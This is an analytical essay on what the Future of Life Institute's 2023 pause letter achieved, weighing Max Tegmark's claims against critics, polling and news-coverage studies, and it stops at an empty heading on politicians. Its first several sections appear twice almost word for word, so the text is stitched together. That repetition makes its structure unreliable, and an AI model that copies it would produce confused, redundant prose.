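# Max Tegmark on what the 2023 AI pause letter achieved, and his critics

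## What the 2023 letter asked for and what Tegmark says it achieved

Max Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the president and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in the training of any stronger model. No lab announced a pause, but six months later Tegmark called the letter a success because he thought it had made people feel safe saying that AI worried them.

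Some of that worry concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Tegmark is in effect claiming that the letter widened the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without ridicule or shunning. How much this claimed success is worth depends on whether FLI had that goal in March or adopted it after the labs kept training.

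### The demands

The Pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023, and its main text fills about two pages. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

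The pause applied only to training. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, said that labs could go on selling their existing systems and that most AI research could continue. FLI added that the demand applied to "a very small pool of actors", since few organisations could train a model at the level the pause covered.

The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as a stand-in for power. A pause could then cover every training run above some threshold. But FLI named no threshold, and elsewhere in the FAQ it described the target as models "larger than GPT-4". Size is a different test, because a developer can spend more compute on a small model by training it for longer. A lab that wanted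 to comply would have had to guess where the line was, and an outsider would have had trouble verifying that the lab had stayed below it.

The signatories also wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors and strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of compute. The signatories replied, "That point is now."

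They gave a wide range of reasons, so a person could sign out of concern about disinformation or unemployment. They asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. The last two are existential risks by the definition above, but that term appears only in the notes, in the titles of cited works, and the word "extinction" does not appear at all.

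Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The total was 27,565 on 5 May, and by September FLI put it above 30,000. The best-known signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, also signed. FLI's list of leading signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, and a voluntary pause would have needed their cooperation.

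FLI's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Tegmark can therefore speak with much more authority about why FLI issued the letter than about why 30,000 people signed it.

### Tegmark's verdict after six months

That September, Tegmark looked back on the letter in interviews with the Guardian, MIT Technology Review and the news site Semafor. In the Semafor interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he made four separate statements that are easy to conflate.

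Tegmark told Albergotti that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," so the public response had overwhelmed him. Outsiders can only check this account of his state of mind against what he said earlier.

Tegmark said his "key goal" had been to legitimise the subject, so that people would feel safe discussing whether to continue "full steam ahead". The documents from March are directly relevant to whether that was his intention.

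He also said that before the letter there was "a huge amount of pent up anxiety", which people did not express for fear of being "branded Luddite scaremongers". He spoke here only of "people", but his remarks elsewhere show that he also had AI researchers and company heads in mind. In a note to the letter, however, FLI cited press interviews from early 2023 in which Sam Altman of OpenAI admitted to being a little scared of AI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind urged caution. If company heads were hiding something, it must have been a more specific view than general concern about risk, such as a wish to slow down.

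Tegmark conceded that nothing had slowed. He said the companies were driving "full speed" towards a cliff and that the United States had no regulation "at all". He told the Guardian much the same. According to The Decoder's report on that interview, *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*, he blamed a race to the bottom, in which each competitor becomes less cautious because the others do, but still considered the letter a success because it brought the dangers of AI into the mainstream.

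A letter can change what people are willing to say without changing what companies do, so Tegmark's position is consistent. He had not given up on a pause. He told Albergotti that AI needed a regulator like the one that approves medicines in the United States, and that if politicians listened to their voters there would be safety standards, which would bring about a pause. On this account, the shift in opinion was a step toward a pause, and he was claiming success for that step.

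### Whether he restated the goal

FLI asked for a pause and did not get one. Six months later its president, Tegmark, said the pause had not been the main point. A sceptic would suspect that he redefined the goal afterwards, which can be checked against what he and FLI said before the outcome was known.

The letter is about the pause. It comes closest to Tegmark's later goal where the signatories insist that "we must ask ourselves" hard questions about AI and that the answers must not rest with "unelected tech leaders". That passage calls for public debate, but it serves as an argument for pausing. I would not put much weight on the omission, though, because people who write an open letter to shift opinion seldom say so in it.

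## What the 2023 letter asked for and what Tegmark says it achieved

Max Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He is president and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in training anything stronger. No lab announced such a pause, but six months later Tegmark called the letter a success because he thought it had made people feel safe saying that AI worried them.

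Some of that worry concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Tegmark in effect claims that the letter widened the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without ridicule or shunning. The value of this claimed success depends partly on whether FLI had that goal in March or adopted it after the labs kept training.

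### The demands

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the Pause letter) is dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They said the pause should be public and verifiable, and should include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

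The letter asked for a pause only in training. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, says labs could keep selling their existing systems and most AI research could continue. FLI said it was addressing "a very small pool of actors", since few organisations could train a model at that level.

The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a proxy for power, so that a pause could cover every training run above some threshold. But FLI named no threshold, and elsewhere in the FAQ it described the target as models "larger than GPT-4". That is a different test, because a developer can use more compute on a small model by training it for longer. A lab that wanted to comply would have had to guess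 where the limit was, and an outsider would have had trouble verifying that the lab had stayed below it.

The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors and strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of compute, and the signatories responded, "That point is now."

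They gave a wide range of reasons, asking whether people should let machines flood the information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. The last two are existential risks by the definition above, but the letter uses that term only in its notes, in the titles of cited works, and never uses the word "extinction". A person could sign because they were concerned about disinformation or unemployment.

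Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 27,565 on 5 May and more than 30,000 by September, when it published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The best-known signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed, as did three researchers at DeepMind, the AI lab of Google's parent company. FLI's list of leading signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, whose cooperation a voluntary pause would have needed.

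FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Tegmark can therefore speak with some authority about why FLI issued the letter, but with much less about why 30,000 people signed it.

### Tegmark's verdict after six months

Tegmark looked back on the letter that September in interviews with the Guardian, MIT Technology Review and the news site Semafor. In the Semafor interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he made four separate statements that are easy to conflate.

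Tegmark told Albergotti that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," and so the public response had overwhelmed him. Outsiders can check this account of his state of mind only against what he said earlier.

Tegmark said his "key goal" had been to legitimise the subject, so that people would feel safe discussing whether to continue "full steam ahead". The documents from March are direct evidence of whether that was his goal.

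He also said that before the letter there was "a huge amount of pent up anxiety", which people did not express for fear of being "branded Luddite scaremongers". He spoke here only of "people", but his remarks elsewhere show that he also had AI researchers and company heads in mind. At least two company heads, however, had already spoken publicly about risk in general. In a note to the letter, the Future of Life Institute cited press interviews from early 2023 in which Sam Altman of OpenAI admitted to being a little scared of AI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind urged caution. If company heads were hiding something, it must have been a more specific view, such as a wish to slow down.

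He conceded that nothing had slowed. He said the companies were driving "full speed" towards a cliff and that there were no rules "at all in the United States". He took a similar line with the Guardian. The Decoder's report on that interview, *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*, says he blamed a race to the bottom, in which each competitor becomes less cautious because the others do, but still counted the letter a success for bringing the subject into the mainstream.

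This is consistent, because a letter can change what people are willing to say without changing what companies do. Tegmark still wanted a pause. He told Albergotti that AI needed a regulator like the one that approves medicines in the United States, and that if politicians listened to their voters, there would be safety standards, which would bring about a pause. On his account, the letter had succeeded in shifting opinion, which was a step towards a pause.

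### Whether he restated the goal

FLI asked for a pause and did not get one, and six months later its president said that the pause had not been the main point. A sceptic will notice that this explanation is convenient. The way to test that suspicion is to look at what he and FLI said before anyone knew the outcome.

The letter is about the pause. It comes closest to Tegmark's later goal where the signatories insist that "we must ask ourselves" hard questions about AI and that the decisions must not rest with "unelected tech leaders". They are calling for public debate there, but as an argument for pausing. The omission is only weak evidence that Tegmark lacked the goal at the time, since people who write an open letter to shift opinion seldom say so in it.

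Tegmark explained his thinking more clearly in a long conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, recorded hours before FLI released the letter. According to a machine-made summary of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark*, he argued that the heads of the labs were idealistic people caught in a race. None of them could slow down alone, because shareholders could replace an executive who tried. The letter would put public pressure on the whole sector at once, so that all the labs could pause together without losing ground to one another. In a verbatim transcript of another part of the conversation, Tegmark and Fridman's *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he describes commercial pressure forcing the labs "to go a little faster than they're comfortable with", and adds that "we need a little more time".

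Here the goal is a coordinated pause, and public opinion is the means of getting it. The obstacle also differs from the one Tegmark described in September. Executives who fear their competitors need a guarantee that everyone will stop, while researchers who fear ridicule need to learn that their colleagues share their worries. An open letter might show researchers this quite well without giving executives any guarantee, which is roughly what Tegmark later claimed had happened.

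On the podcast, Tegmark said that people used to find talk of AI safety kooky but that it was now completely mainstream. That fits poorly with the idea that the subject still needed a letter to make it respectable, but he seems to have meant the technical research field, because he also complained that there was hardly any serious public debate. In the same podcast, he told a parable about Neanderthals who consider breeding *Homo sapiens*. An elder fears that the newcomers will outsmart them, and the others in the cave call him a "Luddite scaremonger". Tegmark used almost the same words in September. He was clearly thinking about how ridicule silences people before the letter came out, though he told the story to illustrate complacency and did not connect it with the letter's purpose.

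The FAQ is harder for him to explain away. The Future of Life Institute wrote there that its "central hope" was for the racing companies to pause and coordinate on safety. Strictly, a hope is not an expectation, and FLI admitted in the same answer that the wider reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It suggested that the letter could help "channel the political will" for them. It also reported that the letter had "given voice to a huge undercurrent of concern" among the public, top researchers, business leaders and policymakers. So the idea of hidden worry was in circulation within days, well before the labs' refusal had become a settled fact. But FLI presented it as a description of the reaction, and gave the pause as the aim. (FLI labelled the FAQ a live document, so some of its wording may be later than the date it carries.)

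Some weeks later Tegmark gave the same account as the FAQ. On *Lever Time*, the podcast of the American investigative news outlet The Lever, he said he had helped launch the letter to get a six-month pause and "set in place safety standards". He was also dissatisfied with the conversation it had started. His main fear was superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and he complained that after countless interviews even the journalists did not want to talk about it, preferring to discuss jobs and misinformation. By September he was marvelling at how the letter "exploded into the public sphere". Perhaps the debate had moved on over the summer, or perhaps people now felt free to voice a general unease about AI while the fear of extinction remained on the margins.

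The statements that most directly support Tegmark's version all date from after the letter. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said in the Future of Life Institute's six-month statement that he had backed the letter to "make the growing fears of more and more AI experts known", and that "we wanted to see how people responded". This is close to what Tegmark told Semafor, so at least one other insider remembered the aim similarly. It is not independent confirmation, because Tallinn also co-founded the institute and his words appeared the day before the Semafor interview.

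Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director and the letter's organiser, instead emphasised the policies the letter had proposed, saying in the same statement that it "wasn't just a warning". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that he now hoped a British government summit would help with "slowing down" AI, and its reporter called this "a subtle reframing" of the six-month goal. By the first anniversary, Aguirre was saying in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the letter had represented a "widespread and rapidly growing concern".

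Tegmark did restate the goal, though he did not make it up. In the spring of 2023, he and FLI wanted a pause and saw public pressure as the way to get it. In September, he said he had mainly wanted to change the public conversation. None of the statements from March to May puts public conversation ahead of a pause. His remark that he never expected an immediate pause may well be true, and nothing he said in the spring rules it out. But a goal first announced after the results are in deserves less credit than one announced beforehand, and FLI never specified in March how much talk, or by whom, would count as success.

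Two claims remain to be tested against outside evidence. The first is that the letter made AI risk a mainstream concern. Tegmark himself gave a rival explanation on Lever Time, where he said that many people had been in denial about AI until they could try it themselves. The second is that the letter exposed agreement that people had kept private. This is true only if many researchers and executives already shared the worry before March 2023 and stayed silent because they feared how others would react.

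## Objections that the letter was unenforceable, hyped and self-serving

Critics objected to the Pause letter within days. Some said that nobody could enforce a pause. Others said that the signatories exaggerated what AI could do and overlooked the people it was already harming, or that a pause would benefit some of those asking for it. The objection about enforcement does little to weaken Tegmark's case, since he says he never expected an immediate pause. The complaint about present harms is more damaging, because if it is right, the public conversation he takes credit for did harm.

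### Enforcement

An AI ethicist interviewed in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum thought the letter usefully drew attention to problems such as voice cloning, but thought nobody could act on it or enforce it. In *'It won't solve the challenges'*, Pringle (2023) reported that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, asked who could stop, whether every country in the world would agree to stop, and why anyone should stop at all. Gates doubted that asking "one particular group" to pause would solve anything. He was hardly neutral, since Microsoft had invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI that January, but a neutral person could have asked the same questions.

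Sam Altman of OpenAI had a narrower complaint. He told an audience at MIT in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause," according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* reports him saying that OpenAI was building "other things on top of GPT-4", which raised safety issues that the signatories had left out. In late March, for instance, OpenAI had released a plug-in that let GPT-4 browse the web. If Altman was right, a lab could comply with the pause and still make its products riskier by building on existing models.

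Tegmark answers that no company can pause alone, so governments have to make them all do it. When he proposed his regulator, modeled on drug approval, Albergotti objected that by the time there is something to test, it may be too late. Tegmark replied that governments already regulate dangerous virus research while it is still in the lab. He also wanted governments to track large clusters of AI chips and to make sellers find out who their big buyers are. Few companies produce these chips, and the clusters use so much power that they are detectable from space. He thought liability law would deal with smaller disasters and slow companies down in the meantime.

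Tegmark called the problem of China "overhyped" and said lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in control, so it has its own reasons to stop a Chinese company from building something that could overthrow it. In his view, each government would first restrain its own companies, and then they would negotiate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. This is a reasonable answer to Gates about superintelligence, but it is weaker for a model slightly better than GPT-4, which no government had much reason to fear.

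Tracking chips also works only while powerful models need a lot of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this point in the AI Snake Oil article *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They noted that a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model could already run on a 2020 laptop, and called containment "a poor fit" for a technology so cheap and widely understood. The laptop model was only comparable to GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, so the pause would not have covered it. But Tegmark expected the same trend to reach stronger models, and compared it to nuclear weapons shrinking to fit in a suitcase. By his own account, then, tracking would provide more time but eventually stop working.

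### What the labs trained during the six months

The proposed pause would have run from late March to late September 2023. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", and that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed it was. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that he told the US Senate on 16 May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, and said in June that it still needed new ideas before concrete work could start. If that was true, the best-known lab did not train its next big model at any point in the proposed pause, but the reason was that it was not ready, and Altman did not say he was complying with the letter.

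In May, Google (2023) announced that its next-generation model, Gemini, was "still in training". The research group Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of the largest models in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. These estimates allow a rough comparison with GPT-4.

| Model | Evidence on timing | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released in March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
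| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini was in training in May 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Announced in November 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Knowledge runs to August 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.76 |
| Grok-1 | In development from about July 2023 | Not on the list of models above 10²⁵ | Probably under 0.5 |

The date for Claude comes from Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) and suggests that at least some of the training took place near the end of the six months or later. The date for Grok-1 comes from Elon Musk's company xAI, which wrote in November 2023 that it had developed the model "over the last four months".

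Only Gemini Ultra looks like a clear breach, and even that is uncertain. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates for Gemini, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude as low-precision. It inferred some of them partly or wholly from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute was known. Gemini's estimated lead over GPT-4 is barely larger than that error. GPT-4 Turbo's estimated lead is only 5%, far smaller than the error, so no outsider could say whether OpenAI would have broken the pause by training it. Altman therefore had a point about the letter's missing detail, at least if compute was the test.

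### Why continued training does not show what the labs wanted

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute said it believed the labs "themselves would like a pause" but might feel competitive pressure to carry on.

Suppose two labs each choose whether to pause or train, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each pair of numbers below gives Lab A's ranking first, then Lab B's.

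| Outcome | Reluctant labs | Eager labs |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A trains, B pauses | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| A pauses, B trains | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Both train | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

For the reluctant labs, if B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by training. If B trains, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by training. A therefore does better by training whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both train and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 from a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of a race to the bottom.

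The eager labs would rather both train than both pause. If B pauses, A gets 2 by pausing and 4 by training, and if B trains, A gets 1 by pausing and 3 by training. Each lab does better by training whatever the other does, so these labs also both train. An outside observer sees the same behaviour from both kinds of lab and can't tell them apart. Gemini's training is therefore evidence neither that Google was happy to race nor for Tegmark's view that the labs were trapped.

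A law would better distinguish reluctant labs from eager ones. Suppose a government fines any lab that trains, and the fine lowers the lab's payoff by 3 points. Both kinds of lab would pause. But the reluctant labs' payoff would rise from 2 to 3 while the eager labs' would fall from 3 to 2, so the reluctant labs have a reason to lobby for the law and the eager labs have a reason to lobby against it. How companies lobby on binding rules is therefore better evidence of what they want than whether they keep training. Their public statements, including the lab chiefs' calls for a slowdown in 2026, are weaker evidence when no law is likely to follow.

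The FAQ also proposed a milder measure than a law, a public commitment by all the labs, which FLI said would relieve the pressure. With the scores above, it would not, because a reluctant lab that trusts its rival to pause still gains by breaking its own promise (4 instead of 3). The promise holds only if each lab prefers a joint pause to being alone in front. Then a lab would train only for fear that the other will, and reassurance might be enough.

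Tegmark described lab executives as idealistic in his conversation with Lex Fridman, and such people might well keep a promise to pause. But he told Albergotti that there was "a lot of money right off the edge of the cliff", and that many of those racing towards it expected to gain enough power there to stop everyone behind them. People who believe that have a strong reason to cheat, so holding them to a pause would require the outside verification that the signatories asked for, and probably the government moratorium too.

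### Hype and present harms

The Pause letter cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its authors objected to the letter. "The harms from so-called AI are real and present," they wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published on 31 March 2023.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) said the signatories had ignored three harms: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproduce oppression and pollute the supply of information, and power is becoming concentrated in a few hands. They attributed this neglect to longtermism, a view they called dangerous, which holds that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They also objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds", arguing that such language leads people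 to trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machine. They wanted laws to make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Narayanan and Kapoor matched each of the letter's questions with an existing problem. In response to the signatories' worry about floods of machine-made propaganda, they pointed out in AI Snake Oil that spreading disinformation is harder than writing it. They thought the likelier danger was that people would rely on tools that get things wrong. The news site CNET had used an AI tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. Where the signatories feared the loss of all jobs, Narayanan and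 Kapoor pointed to workers earning less than $2 an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT. They called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that makes a product sound more powerful than it is. They predicted that companies would respond by locking their models down, which would make it harder for outsiders to find flaws.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied in its FAQ that present harms were "deeply concerning" too, and that the two kinds of problem were "not mutually exclusive". It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. FLI admitted that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but models have improved so much since then that the charge of hype is now much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that size was no longer the main source of progress, yet developers kept scaling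 up. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's later model Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4.

An accurate warning can still draw attention away from other concerns. Tegmark has answered the critics by saying that infighting helps Big Tech. The two sides shared some demands, including watermarks for synthetic media and legal responsibility for developers. Gebru and her co-authors also agreed that unelected tech leaders should not make decisions about AI, though they added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not either, and that migrants, artists and gig workers should have a say. Tegmark's reply is a decent argument for an alliance, but it does not settle whether talk of extinction makes people care less about other concerns.

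Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in all, mostly American and some British. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was to happen and how large the impact would be, though not every experiment included all three questions.

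As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the equivalent ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second increase could easily be due to chance. Participants in every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

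One result favored the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of tests, this narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p-value of 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. The estimate there was a rise of 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

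This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public indifferent to bias or job losses. It is much less informative about the critics' main worry. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that fears of catastrophe had "diverted resources". That complaint concerns funding and the time of researchers and legislators, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure. The experiments also began ten months after the letter, so even the control group had lived through a year of headlines about AI and extinction.

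### Who stood to gain

Elon Musk was the most obvious target for the charge of self-interest. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, his foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, which made it the institute's largest listed donor. He founded xAI on 9 March 2023, less than two weeks before the date on the letter. He was therefore setting up a competitor when he asked the leading labs to stop, and by July, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended, xAI was developing its own model.

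The blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* made the charge more general, arguing that a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would mainly hit OpenAI, "providing time for other companies to catch up", and some of those companies employed signatories. The compute estimates lend this some support. Grok-1 was probably well below GPT-4, so xAI could have kept developing it during the pause without breaking any rule.

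The same estimates also count against it. OpenAI said it had no bigger model in training, and the training run that the pause would most clearly have stopped was Google's. Six months would also have been too short for xAI to catch up, since its first model on Epoch AI's list, Grok-2, came out in August 2024. FLI had said in its FAQ that other countries could not catch up in that time, and the same seems to have been true of a well-funded company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher on AI risk, objected that six months was too short. He wanted an indefinite pause because he thought it might take decades to learn how to make a superhuman AI safe.

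Tegmark has defended Musk, and one could do so by comparing him to the reluctant labs. Someone who sincerely wants everybody to stop may still decide to compete if nobody does. Musk's behaviour is therefore consistent with sincerity, but it is not evidence of it, because an eager competitor would also have welcomed a pause by his rivals.

Other critics thought the warnings themselves benefited the AI industry. In a 2023 editorial reproduced by the AI Now Institute, the journal Nature argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop it, which "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Narayanan and Kapoor's charge of criti-hype is much the same argument.

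The theory that companies spread fear of AI to advertise it does not explain why some of the biggest sellers dismissed the danger or said little about it. When Google presented Gemini in May 2023, its section on responsibility was about labelling synthetic images and did not mention losing control of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the idea that AI would wipe out humanity, and his name appeared on the letter only because somebody had added it without his consent. The theory could still be true of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023.

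## Whether the letter made AI risk a mainstream concern

During 2023, AI risk became a more mainstream concern in the news, in public opinion, in what politicians talked about and in what governments did. FLI can claim some credit for what politicians said, but the evidence that it changed news coverage or public opinion is much weaker.

### News coverage

Coverage of AI rose sharply about four months before the letter, when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after the release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it.

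The tone also became more negative. Two annotators read 400 randomly chosen sentences about danger, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. The share that described vague threats from AI roughly doubled, to around 30%, but specific dangers such as AI-assisted fraud also contributed to the increase.

The later period began 16 weeks before the date on the letter, so this comparison can't separate the letter's effect from that of everything else that followed ChatGPT. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives weekly counts for 24,827 articles about language models. Stories about regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May 2023, more than six weeks after the date on the letter. The researchers tentatively linked the surge to a White House meeting with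 technology executives on 4 May. Alarm was far from the norm, since their tone-rating software classed only about 6% of all the articles as negative.

Sweden is a good place to look for Tegmark's influence, since he is Swedish-American and the national media use him as an expert. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces about AI that leading Swedish newspapers had published by October 2023. They found that the pieces tended to emphasise short-term risks more from 2022 onwards. They also wrote that much media attention had turned to human extinction since the letter, but they did not measure this. One of the columns they cited, by Ezra Klein in the New York Times, appeared on 12 March, before the letter.

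### Public opinion

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, which has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said so was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023, with about 11,000 people in each of the last two surveys. The rise over those last eight months is large, but the question measures general unease rather than fear of extinction, and other events in that period could also have caused it.

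Many Americans worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence before FLI published the pause letter. In late January 2023, 55% of 805 adults polled by Monmouth University were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. In early April, YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults and found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults on 9–15 May, reported by The Hill (2023), about six in ten saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but the results give no sign of a jump in late March, when the letter came out.

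Tegmark told Albergotti that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter", and cited one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. YouGov first asked about a pause on 3 April, in a question that described the letter, so that poll has no earlier figure to compare with. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of some 28 surveys, found that the results of later polls varied with the pollster and the wording.

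| Poll, all in 2023 | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | A description of the letter, then a question about a six-month pause "on some kinds of AI development" | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same, plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Only the question about the pause | 57% | 22% |
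| Rethink Priorities | Arguments for and against a pause on AI research | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | A question about a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

Another YouGov poll on AI Impacts' list found 80% support, with almost nobody undecided. There is little evidence from outside the United States. Wodecki (2023), in *Two-thirds of the Public Want to Pause Development of AI*, reported a commercial survey in six nations whose result was similar to that of YouGov's first poll.

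YouGov randomly assigned its 1,000 respondents to the three wordings from 7–11 April, which makes the poll a small experiment. People who read about the letter were 4 percentage points more likely to support a pause than people who read only the question. With roughly 330 people per wording, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Reading about the letter therefore did little to persuade people on the spot, though many of them may have heard of it already.

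Few people cared enough about AI for it to affect their politics. In the second YouGov poll, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. According to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue.

### What politicians said

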